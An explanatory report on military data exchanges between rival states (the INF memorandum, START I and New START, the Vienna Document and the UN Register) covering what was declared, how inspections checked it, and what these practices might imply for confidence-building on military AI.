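# Military data exchanges between rivals: START, the Vienna Document, the UN Register and what they imply for military AI

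## What are military data exchanges?

A military data exchange is an agreed, repeated handover of information about military forces between states, including states that regard each other as possible enemies. One of the most detailed accompanied the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987 and which committed both to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) lists the missiles and launchers each side had on 1 November of that year. The Soviet Union reported 470 deployed intermediate-range missiles and 356 non-deployed ones, and broke the figures down by base. It reported nine SS-20 missiles and nine launchers at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, and gave the base's coordinates as 55°09′47″ north and 26°54′21″ east. The United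 States gave the same kind of detail, including 40 Pershing II missiles at Neu-Ulm in West Germany, four of them spares, and 101 cruise missiles at Greenham Common in England.

A second of latitude is about 31 metres, so each government was telling the other where its missile bases were to within a few tens of metres. An officer planning a strike on Postavy would have asked for its coordinates first. Moreover, the SS-20 travelled on a large truck so that an enemy would have trouble finding it. The disclosure also went beyond the rival government, since the American edition of the memorandum has a footnote with a telephone number for people who wanted to ask about the site diagrams and photographs.

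Part of the explanation is that the treaty required these missiles to be destroyed, and the location of a missile that will soon be destroyed has little military value. That does not explain START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which also required both sides to disclose locations but covered long-range nuclear weapons that they intended to keep in large numbers. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* requires the parties to give coordinates, generally to the nearest minute, which is a little under two kilometres of latitude.

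### Basic terms

The entry for Postavy is part of a declaration, a state's own official statement of what it holds, where it holds it, or what it spends. A state's holdings are the weapons or other military assets it possesses at a given date, such as the Soviet missiles and launchers at Postavy. Forces move and declarations go out of date, so states can send notifications between full declarations. These are fixed-format messages that each report one change or event, such as the transfer of a missile to another base. Under START I, the two sides exchanged a full set of data every six months and kept it current with notifications, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*.

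The parties also need to agree on what to count, and the INF memorandum opens with twelve definitions. The base at Neu-Ulm housed 24 training missile stages as well as 40 missiles, and the memorandum classes full-scale dummies of this kind as support equipment. Without that rule, an honest American declaration and an honest Soviet count of the base could have differed.

States check each other's declarations partly from a distance, using national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote methods. They can also agree to on-site inspections, in which one party's inspectors visit another party's facility and compare what is there with the declaration. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes how the successor to START I combined declarations with inspections. A database gave the numbers, types and locations of the weapons the treaty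 limited, notifications covered the same weapons, and inspections let each side confirm what the other had told it.

A declaration is correct if the declared items are as described, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors who find the nine SS-20s declared at Postavy have confirmed that entry, but their visit does very little to show that the declaration is complete, because Moscow would have hidden a tenth missile somewhere else.

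### The four main instruments

The START treaties are the best-known of these arrangements. New START, the last of them, entered into force in 2011. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START* describes the treaty's terms and decline. START also had separate rules for releasing data to the public. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists START I notifications whose contents the parties could release after three months.

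The Vienna Document dates from 1990 and belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 members across North America, Europe and Central Asia. The OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency* describes how officials meet in Vienna every December to exchange information about their armed forces. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) covers the agreement's recent history.

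The other two instruments are open to every member of the United Nations. The General Assembly agreed on the UN Report on Military Expenditures (the UN expenditure report) in 1980 and set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms (the UN Register) in 1991. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) collects the returns for the UN Register. Wezeman and Wezeman's *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* compares both instruments with the OSCE's exchanges.

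| | START I and New START | Vienna Document | UN Register | UN expenditure report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and Russia; START I also bound Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | 57 OSCE states | Any UN member | Any UN member |
| What states declare | Numbers, types and locations of long-range nuclear missiles, launchers and bombers, with related facilities | Military organisation, manpower, major weapons, defence plans and budgets | Exports and imports of major arms and small arms; holdings are optional | Military spending in the previous year |
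| Binding force | Treaty law | Politically binding: governments have promised, but it is not treaty law | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Public? | In part | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checked? | Inspections and national technical means | Inspections, evaluation visits and observation of exercises | No inspections; outsiders can compare returns with other records | No inspections |
| Status in late 2026 | New START expired on 5 February 2026, with no successor | Still applies; Russia has not carried it out since 2022 | Continues; about a third of UN members reported in 2023 | Continues; about a third of UN members reported for 2022 |
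| Described by | NTI; Congressional Research Service | German Federal Foreign Office; Wezeman and Wezeman | UNODA; Wezeman and Wezeman | Wezeman and Wezeman |

The START declarations told each side the other's totals, without which the agreed limits would have meant little. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty, stopped sending data and continued to refuse inspections, but promised to stay within the limits. The United States then withheld its own data. With data exchanges and inspections halted, American officials detected no Russian breakout, NTI reports, but in three consecutive annual reports they could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

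The Vienna Document does not limit how many weapons a state may hold. A government that declares more tanks than it did last year has not violated it, and its neighbours learn of an increase they might otherwise have had to guess at, perhaps wrongly. Diplomats call this a confidence- and security-building measure, a step such as sharing information or announcing exercises in advance that aims to reduce fear of attack without limiting forces. The two UN instruments have a similar purpose, although the Register's founders also hoped that openness would discourage states from building up weapons. Zagorski (2024) points out that confidence-building measures can stand alone, as in the Vienna Document, or form part of a treaty with hard limits, as they did in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons.

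A state may also leave a confidence-building exchange while still observing a limit, or the reverse. In 2023, Russia took part in almost none of these exchanges. It had suspended New START and left the Vienna Document, and Wezeman and Wezeman found that it reported to neither UN instrument that year.

Nothing has yet replaced the exchanges that lapsed. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The statement also set no date for the dialogue. China was never a party to the START treaties and has consistently rejected three-way reduction talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, as Reuters noted in The Korea Times' *Trump,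 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Prospects for the European exchange look no better. In early December Yulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in a future mechanism. Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026) carries her remarks, which she made to a Russian state news agency.

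### What the UN Register records

The name of the UN Register of Conventional Arms suggests an inventory of the world's weapons. It is mainly a record of trade. Each year the UN asks its members for their exports and imports in seven categories:

- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
- large-calibre artillery
- combat aircraft, including armed drones
- attack helicopters, including rotary-wing armed drones
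- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

The UN Register added small arms later, largely because of concern about illicit trafficking. Governments may also report their holdings and the weapons they buy from their own industry as background information. Wezeman and Wezeman observe that the UN "requests" the trade figures but "invites" the background information, which signals a lower level of commitment. Accordingly, few governments provide it. Of 70 reports for 2022, 12 gave holdings and 4 gave purchases from national production.

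The UN Register gives only a partial picture of a rival's strength because states need not report weapons they build for their own forces. If a country exports a tank, both it and the importer should report the transfer, so one return can expose a gap in the other. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade. That is high for a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't measure how well the Register covers the arsenals of states that make most of their own weapons. The trade returns are also incomplete. The American report for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but Wezeman and Wezeman found at least 17 more in other public records, including 12 for Qatar.

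### The transparency-security trade-off

Information that proves compliance can also help a rival to attack, copy or counter a force. This is the transparency-security trade-off, and Postavy is a simple example. If Moscow had declared only that it owned 826 intermediate-range missiles, Washington would not have known where to go to check the number. The coordinates of the base allowed inspectors to visit and count, but the United States could also have used them to aim warheads at the base in a war.

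Governments can reduce the problem by choosing how much to reveal. The INF memorandum gave the coordinates of each Soviet base to the second, but it gave only the boundaries of the surrounding deployment area, where the launchers could operate away from base. Around Postavy, these boundaries enclose a four-sided area about 50 kilometres from north to south and 60 from east to west. Washington could learn from the memorandum where the nine launchers were based and roughly where they might go, but not where a given launcher would be on a given night. In a crisis, that information would have mattered most to both sides.

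### Models, training runs and compute

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto proposes that states inside and outside the OSCE region draw on the Vienna Document for confidence-building measures on military AI. The concern is that military uses of AI could lead to misperception, unintended escalation and proliferation. Readers need three terms from computing to judge whether the older practice of data exchange could carry over to AI.

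An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers automatically using examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules written by a programmer. Armed forces might use a model to pick out vehicles in drone footage or sort intelligence reports. The process that sets the numbers is called a training run. The computer tries the model on data, measures the error, changes the numbers slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips and weeks or months. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train a model and to run it each time somebody uses it, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

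Of the three, compute is most like what states have declared in the past, because chips are physical objects and data centres are buildings with coordinates. A finished model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can copy to another computer without moving anything a satellite could photograph.

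## What did START and New START require each side to declare?

Long-range missiles, submarines and bombers are large enough to count one by one, and the START treaties required each side to do so. Under New START, each government sent the other a database on its own forces twice a year. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary the US State Department prepared for the Senate in 2010, explains what went into the database and often why. The public has seen little of the completed databases, but *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, shows what they would look like. It includes model databases for all five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

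### The database, section by section

The database had nine sections, and Section I set out the rules for filling in the others. A party could not leave an entry blank, so there could be no later argument about what a blank meant. It had to enter three dashes if it had no such weapon or facility, or three asterisks if the item existed and the data would follow.

Section II gave the three totals that the treaty limited: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads counted for them, and deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each total was the sum of base-by-base figures in later sections, so an officer in Washington could add up the figures for Russian bases and check them against the Russian total.

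Section III covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). For each base, it listed the number of deployed missiles, the warheads on them, the missiles in reserve and the launchers. A missile counted as deployed only while it was in a launcher. When a crew removed a missile from its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed, and the owner had to change both entries.

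New START's warhead figure was the actual number of reentry vehicles on the missiles, which are the parts that carry weapons back down through the atmosphere. Under START I, each type of missile was assigned a fixed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many. If the agreed number was ten and a particular missile carried six, that missile still counted as ten warheads. The rival could therefore calculate the warhead total for a START I base from the number of missiles, whereas a New START total gave it new information.

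Section IV gave similar figures for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and listed each submarine under its home base. Section V covered heavy bombers. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting loaded weapons would have given zero, even though the weapons are stored on or near the air bases. The negotiators agreed to count one warhead per bomber instead. The United States justified this by arguing that bombers fly too slowly for a surprise first strike and are therefore less destabilizing than missiles.

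Bombers move between bases, so the database recorded each aircraft's home base and its actual location. A bomber visiting another airfield could appear twice, but the parties counted only the home-base entry towards the limits.

The remaining sections contained less about numbers and more about identification and access:

- Section VI listed missiles and launchers at space launch sites.
- Section VII gave technical data, such as the length, diameter and weight of each missile type and the dimensions of its launch canister, the tube in which some missiles travel.
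- Section VIII described the features that set one variant of a bomber apart from another. The United States had to list them for the B-52G and B-52H, but not for the B-2A.
- Section IX listed the facilities open to inspection and those closed to it, the airports where inspectors would arrive, the routes their aircraft would fly and the former bases that no longer held treaty weapons.

Inspectors could check their measurements against the technical data. Without agreed dimensions, a host could have presented one type of missile as another, and inspectors would have had little evidence to challenge the claim.

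The New START database did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons, so even a complete declaration fell well short of a full account of a country's nuclear arsenal. The State Department commentary lists both as subjects that Washington wanted to raise in later talks.

### The timetable

The two presidents signed New START on 8 April 2010, and each side then had until 23 May, 45 days later, to hand over site diagrams of the facilities that inspectors might visit. This deadline came months before either legislature approved the treaty. The first full set of data was due by 22 March 2011, 45 days after the treaty entered into force on 5 February. Photographs of the weapons had the same deadline, but neither side had to supply any that it had already given under START I.

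From then on, each side replaced the entire database every six months. The periods began on 1 March and 1 September, and the update was due within 30 days of the end of each. Between updates, each side had five days to report any event that changed an entry, such as the arrival of a missile at a base.

Warhead numbers were the exception, and the parties updated them only every six months. The commentary gives no reason, but a plausible one is that continuous updates would have shown when a base changed the number of warheads on its missiles, which is closer to operational planning than the number of missiles there. The inspected side disclosed how many warheads individual missiles carried only when briefing inspectors who had already arrived at the base.

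START I had followed almost the same schedule. The US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* sets a deadline of 30 days after entry into force for the first update and five days for reporting later changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, a copy of the official American commentary, the two sides had already exchanged data current on 1 September 1990, eleven months before they signed the treaty, so each government knew the other's declared holdings when it accepted the limits.

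The two governments sent most of this data through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices they kept for such messages. Under New START, if one side included a figure in the first exchange, that did not mean the other side agreed with it.

### Serial numbers and coordinates

Inspectors cannot tell from totals whether a missile they see in June is the same one they saw at another base in March. The treaties therefore used unique identifiers, serial numbers that the owner applies and never reuses. START I required them only on ICBMs for mobile launchers. A state could drive these missiles, unlike those in silos, from one base to another and show them to inspectors twice.

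The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* sets out how each side had to number its missiles under START I. The owner applied the number with its own technology, so it did not have to let the other side attach a device to its missiles. If a missile travelled in a canister and already existed when the treaty was signed, only the canister was numbered. Later missiles had one number on the canister and another on the first stage inside. The owner had to declare which numbers went together, so it could not give a missile a new identity by moving it to a new canister. The owner could not change the numbers, and if inspectors could not see one, the owner had to copy it onto a visible part of the surface.

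New START extended unique identifiers to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. The notifications therefore recorded the history of each one, and an inspector who read a missile's identifier could compare the missile's location with the one listed in the database.

Coordinates were harder to negotiate. According to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the official analysis, START I generally gave coordinates in minutes, where the INF memorandum had used seconds, because of Soviet concerns that more precise figures might have military value. If two similar-looking sites lay within a minute of each other, the receiving side could ask which was which. The other side then had 15 days to describe the difference or add enough seconds to the coordinates to tell the sites apart. New START kept coordinates to the nearest minute for test launchers and for silos in a group.

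Coordinates rounded to the minute are precise enough for an analyst to match an entry to a silo on a satellite photograph, but far too coarse for aiming a warhead at a hardened silo. The rounding probably protected less than Soviet officers hoped, because silos do not move and American satellites had been photographing them for decades. Its main benefit may have been that Moscow did not have to hand over targeting data itself.

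### One missile from factory to scrapyard

The US Department of Defense publishes the forms for New START notifications on one of its websites. A reader can use them to trace every message that Russia would have had to send about a hypothetical solid-fuelled, road-mobile ICBM of its own.

| Event | Form | Deadline | What Washington learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missile leaves the factory | Format 9 | At least 48 hours before | Type, unique identifier, factory and date of exit |
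| It arrives at a base or store | Format 3 | Within 5 days | Its new location and the number of such missiles now there |
| A crew loads it into a launcher | Format 3 | Within 5 days | The missile and launcher are now deployed |
| A crew removes it for maintenance | Format 3 | Within 5 days | The missile and launcher are now non-deployed |
| Russia plans to destroy it | Format 21 | At least 30 days before | Place and planned starting date |
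| Destruction begins | Format 22 | Within 5 days | Date and method |
| Destruction ends | Format 23 | Within 5 days | Date, and where to view the remains if they are on display |

A missile first counts under the treaty when it leaves the factory. Russia must give 48 hours' warning, so the United States has time to point a satellite at the gate and watch the missile come out. This rule covers only solid-fuelled missiles. Once a missile has left, it must reach another declared facility within 30 days, so Russia cannot avoid accounting for it by leaving it permanently in transit.

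Every message has a reference number. For instance, RNC/SOA 15-0212/9 would be the 212th Russian message of 2015, written in Format 9. A later message about the same missile cites the earlier one in a reference field and repeats the missile's unique identifier, so analysts in Washington could build a file on a single missile over many years. A missile that turned up without a factory notice would have stood out.

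When the missile reaches the end of its life, Russia has to destroy its first stage by one of a few agreed methods. It can blow the stage up, or it can burn out the fuel and then either cut the empty casing in two or make a hole in it at least a metre across. If it washes the fuel out instead, it has to crush, flatten or halve the casing. The remains normally lie in the open for 60 days so that satellites can photograph them, and inspectors can visit during the first 30. The launch canister also has to lie in the open for 60 days, in two pieces.

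If Russia instead used the missile in a test flight, it would first send a Format 15 announcing the planned date, the launch area and the area where the reentry vehicles should land. After the launch, a Format 3 would remove the missile from the database.

There is one gap in the record. When the launcher drives out of its base on patrol with the missile aboard, Moscow sends nothing.

### What each side could keep from the other

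That gap was deliberate. New START placed no restriction on where a deployed mobile launcher could go. The commentary explains that mobile missiles in the field can survive an attack, which makes both sides safer. If a country's missiles are hard to find, its rival has less to gain from striking first, and its own leaders have less reason to fire early for fear of losing them. Declaring the missiles' positions would have removed these benefits.

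START I had required more detail about the movements of mobile launchers. A launcher's owner had to give 24 hours' notice before moving it to another base. Within 48 hours of its arrival, the owner had to report where it had been, giving at least one location for every four days it had spent outside its normal deployment area. The rival could use this information to confirm that the launcher that arrived was the one that had set out, but most of it came too late to be of much use for attacking the launcher on the road.

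According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, START I let a party suspend most notifications during an "operational dispersal", in which a state sends its forces away from their bases for security reasons. That party still had to announce missile launches under a separate agreement, and it had to send a full set of updated data once the obligation to notify resumed. The negotiators evidently did not expect either government to report its movements during a serious crisis.

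Both treaties gave shipyards special treatment. New START listed a missile submarine at its home base even during a long overhaul in a shipyard. Listing the shipyard in the database would have opened it to inspection, and according to the commentary, neither party could have adequately protected sensitive equipment and technology there. Inspectors looking for a missile tube might have seen how the other side built its submarines. Satellites can generally track submarines in any case, so both governments accepted that the database would give false locations for each side's submarines in overhaul.

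The parties also gave other activities smaller protections from scrutiny. New START banned concealment that would hinder satellites from checking compliance, but let each side keep using covers and weather shelters at its ICBM bases. It also exempted test bombers from inspection, but limited each side to ten so that neither could hide a bomber force under that label.

### What the public could learn

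In May 1994 the parties to START I also decided, for each type of notification, what information they could make public. The 2002 edition of the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* sorts 153 types into three groups.

Either side could publish 100 of the notification types three months after the activity had ended. These included the six-monthly database, so the public could eventually read how many missiles Russia had at each base. For another 29, the sender could extend the three-month delay for as long as it liked. Many of these dealt with mobile launchers, exercises and dispersals. The remaining 24 stayed secret, including reports of flight tests, of weapons lost in accidents and of objections to particular inspectors.

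The parties could never publish site coordinates, or inspectors' names and passport numbers, from any group of notifications. Moscow and Washington already had each other's coordinates, so the rule on coordinates could only protect the sites from third parties. The six-monthly updates did not contain coordinates, which made the rest easy to publish. The parties could send coordinates separately, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* describes a separate agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams, which the two foreign ministers signed on the same day as the treaty.

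New START was much more restrictive about what one side could reveal about the other. Each could freely publish only the three totals that the treaty limited. To publish anything else about its rival, such as the number of missiles at a base, it needed consent in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the two sides' committee for questions about the treaty.

A government could still publish data on its own forces. *Where is the New START data* (2011), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, pointed out that the United States could release all its own data without asking Moscow, except for coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams. Washington was reluctant at first. When the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen asked whether the contents of the exchanges would become public, the administration replied that they were all classified, although it might later release some very general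 numbers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which reported this reply, asked how the treaty could be transparent if the public learned less from it than from its predecessor.

The complaint was fair with regard to the public, because other governments and independent researchers lost a regular source on Russian forces and had to rely more on their own estimates. But the secrecy did not weaken the exchange itself, since each party still received the other's full declaration. The American right to publish became more useful in 2023, when the United States released data on its own forces after Russia had suspended its participation.

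### Why New START asked for less

Much of the data that START I required was for checking limits that New START dropped. START I restricted throw-weight, which is roughly the load a missile can carry, so the parties had to declare a throw-weight for each missile type and report increases. It also allowed no more than half of a country's rail-mobile launchers to be on routine movement at once, and a party had to announce each departure and return so the other could keep count. The START I protocol has 17 paragraphs on notifications of movement, while New START has six, most of which concern bombers.

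The change is clearest in telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts during a test flight, such as its acceleration and engine behaviour. With a few exceptions, START I required each side to leave these broadcasts unencrypted and to hand over recordings of its flight tests. Only the side that supplied a recording could make it public, according to the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*.

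Telemetry recordings helped to check two figures in the START I database. Engineers could use them to estimate a missile's throw-weight and to see how many reentry vehicles it released. The number released mattered because the warhead number for a new missile type depended on the largest number it had carried in a test. Telemetry lost most of its purpose as evidence of compliance under New START, because that treaty had no throw-weight limit and inspectors could look at the front of a missile and count the reentry vehicles.

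New START still kept a small exchange. Each year the two sides could agree to share telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five. In his letter to the Senate, included in the US Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), President Obama described this as a step "for increased transparency". A side that received a poor recording had 180 days to complain, and it could buy the equipment it needed to play the recordings back.

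New START also required less forecasting than START I. Under START I, each side had to declare by 1 February each year how many weapons of each type it expected to have deployed at the end of December. The forecast was not binding, but a side that expected to exceed it had to give 30 days' notice. New START required forecasts only of the weapons due for conversion or destruction that year.

Cost was another reason. In July 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev had told their negotiators to make verification simpler and cheaper than under START I, and the Congressional Research Service judged that the resulting system was both. The two governments could accept some of these cuts because START I had already given them photographs and measurements of most of the weapons. They carried the technical data over into the new database.

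New START required more than START I in some respects. Every missile and bomber had to carry a unique identifier, and each side had to give notice when a bomber spent more than 24 hours abroad, whereas START I had covered only visits to declared facilities at home. Each side also had to declare the real number of warheads on its deployed missiles and let the other side's inspectors check. In return, each side could load each missile as it wished, and only the warheads actually on it were counted. Under START I, a country that removed warheads from some of its missiles generally got no credit unless it lowered the official number for every missile of that type at a base or, for submarines, across an ocean fleet.

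## How could a rival tell whether a declaration was true and complete?

New START inspectors could ask to see inside a Russian missile silo and count the warheads on the missile. This gave them very good evidence about that missile, some evidence about the hundreds they did not examine, and none about any missile that Russia had left out of its database. Inspections are a good way to check that a declaration is correct, but it is much harder to check that it is complete. In the 1980s Moscow left missiles out of one declaration and whole laboratories out of another. Western governments learned about the missiles only after communist rule collapsed in East Germany, and about the laboratories only after a Soviet scientist defected.

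### Inspecting a missile base

Each side could make up to ten Type One inspections a year, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out the procedure, and an American visit to a Russian silo base would have gone roughly as follows.

A team of up to ten inspectors lands at one of two agreed airports, and its leader names the base within four hours. Russia then has one hour to freeze activity there, which means it may not take missiles or large containers off the site, open silo doors or start work on warheads. It has 24 hours to bring the team to the base.

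When the inspectors arrive, their Russian escorts hand over written figures, including the number of warheads on every missile deployed at the base. The team leader chooses one missile to examine only after receiving these figures, so Russia has to commit to a figure for each missile without knowing which one the Americans will pick.

At the silo, the inspectors use a satellite receiver to compare its coordinates with those in the database. They watch from within 50 metres as the door opens, and they can check that any vehicle approaching the silo isn't carrying spare reentry vehicles. The crew removes the missile's front section and may take it out of sight to put a cover over each reentry vehicle, which hides the design. The inspectors can look at the covers beforehand, and afterwards they can search the workspace for any reentry vehicle the crew has removed. Each inspector then has up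 to 15 minutes to view the front section from within five metres. If the Russians declared four reentry vehicles and the inspectors count four, the entry for that missile is correct.

Some missiles also carry decoys or ballast, which could look like warheads. The host has to satisfy the inspectors that these objects are not nuclear, and may use a neutron detector to do so.

During the same visit, the team can look inside one silo that Russia has declared empty, inspect the base's maintenance facility, and read the unique identifier on every missile in reserve.

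A host might try to defeat an inspection by sending most of its weapons away. If fewer than half of a base's ICBMs were present, the team could go to another base or fly home without using one of its ten inspections. The threshold was 30 percent for submarine missiles and 70 percent for bombers.

Each side could make up to eight Type Two inspections a year at places without deployed missiles, such as stores, repair plants, test ranges and former bases. Inspectors there counted missiles and launchers but not warheads. They also read identifiers and confirmed that weapons the other side had reported as destroyed had in fact been destroyed. A state destroying solid-fuelled missiles had to let the remains pile up twice a year, so that inspectors could see at least half of that year's total in two visits.

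### How much ten checks can show

The inspectors examined only a small sample of the missiles, and the value of a sample depends on how many entries are false. Suppose a state declares N items, m of the entries are false, and inspectors check n of them at random. If they always recognise a false entry when they see one, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n entries from N. C(N − m, n) is the number of those choices that contain only true entries. The fraction is therefore the chance that the inspectors miss every false entry, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that they find at least one.

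Suppose a state declares 100 missiles, and ten of them carry more warheads than it declared. The first missile the inspectors choose has a 90 percent chance of matching its entry. If it does, 89 of the remaining 99 also match, and so on. The chance that five checks find nothing wrong is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96, or about 58 percent, so the inspectors catch the state about 42 percent of the time. With ten checks, they catch it about 67 percent of the time.

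| False entries in a list of 100 | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 42% | 68% |
| 10 | 42% | 67% | 90% |

A single false entry will probably go undetected, but a few extra warheads on one missile make little difference when the limit is 1,550. To gain a real advantage, a state would have to falsify many entries and accept a much higher risk of being caught.

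The chance of catching a false declaration depends far more on the share of false entries than on the length of the list. If a state lists 400 missiles and 40 of the entries are false, ten checks have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, almost the same as for a list of 100 with ten false entries. If the state keeps up the deception for three years and inspectors make ten fresh checks each year, their chance of catching it rises to about 96 percent.

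These figures somewhat overstate New START's ability to detect cheating. Each inspection of a bomber base left one fewer for missiles, and inspectors chose a base before they chose a missile, so they were not drawing at random from the whole list. A careful cheat could also have put its extra warheads on submarines that were often at sea. On the other hand, inspectors could go first to any base that satellite photographs or other intelligence gave them reason to suspect.

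### Weapons that are not on the list

N includes only declared items, so a missile left off the list cannot be in the sample, even if inspectors check every entry.

New START inspectors looked for undeclared missiles, but only within the site they were visiting. They could visit declared and formerly declared facilities but could not demand to see a suspicious building anywhere else.

Satellites can photograph silos and submarines, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide from above. New START restricted concealment and barred each side from blinding or jamming the other's satellites. But if a missile fits inside an ordinary shed, a photograph of the shed will not show whether the missile is there.

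Watching production helps a rival check a declaration because any hidden missile must first be built. Factory notices let the other side keep its own count of solid-fuelled missiles as they came out. To build undeclared missiles, a state would need a secret factory, or it would have to move them out of a known one without notice and risk being seen by satellite.

Unique identifiers make a hidden missile harder to use. If inspectors at a repair plant find a missile whose number is missing from the database, they have evidence that the declaration was incomplete. The owner therefore has to keep its secret missiles away from every declared base, store and repair plant, which means building a second set of facilities and staffing them with people who will keep quiet. Satellites or spies could detect any of these additional sites, so each one increases the risk of discovery.

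Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, originally lacked such methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the International Atomic Energy Agency's original system concentrated on declared nuclear plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then strengthened the system, and under the newer agreements the agency can much more easily follow up a tip from a national intelligence service by asking to visit a suspect site.

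Baker also found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, among which he counts those of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. This is encouraging, although undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. The INF Treaty also had one embarrassing episode that is hard to classify.

### The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy all its SS-23s, small mobile missiles with ranges at the lower end of what the treaty covered. Moscow declared 200 when it signed in December 1987 and raised the figure to 239 when the treaty entered into force. In October 1989 it announced that it had finished destroying them. American inspectors had watched the destruction, so Washington had good evidence that the declared missiles were gone.

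The Soviet Union left 72 SS-23 missiles out of its figures, almost a quarter of the total of 311. It had transferred 24 each to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany about two years before signing the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

Washington learned of them in March 1990, more than two years after the first declaration and four years after the transfers. Accounts of the discovery differ. *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990), a Newsday story in the Roanoke Times, described an American military mission that had driven through East Germany and photographed what it took to be a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. Three weeks later, an Associated Press story in the same paper (1990) reported that Washington had questioned Moscow after an East German news report, and that Soviet officials had confirmed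 sending missiles to all three countries.

Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, gave the least flattering account of how American agencies learned about the SS-23s. In *The SS-23 Issue*, Hyde (1990) wrote that the agencies had suspected nothing until the East Europeans told them, and would not have found out without the political changes in Eastern Europe. Hyde was a critic of arms control and wanted the Senate to be wary of START, but the timing supports him, since East Germany and Czechoslovakia had shed their communist governments only months before.

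Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, since it had transferred the SS-23s to its allies before it signed the treaty, and those allies were not parties to it. The United States replied that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith, because it was supposed to declare and destroy every SS-23. If the Soviet reading was right, the declaration was correct under the treaty's rules but still gave a false picture of how many missiles there were.

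The 72 missiles had little effect on the military balance in Europe, which may be why Baker does not count them as a major failure. But they had connecting sections that would have allowed them to carry nuclear warheads, and Washington spent years persuading the new owners to destroy first these sections and then the missiles. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had a few missiles in 1997. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the shorter-range missiles held by Germany and the East European states were destroyed between 1991 and 2002.

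### The Soviet biological weapons declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft included on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's written testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). When the Soviet Union ratified the convention, it stated that it had no biological weapons and so had nothing to report.

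The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some facilities belonged to ministries and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime, and together they could have started to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

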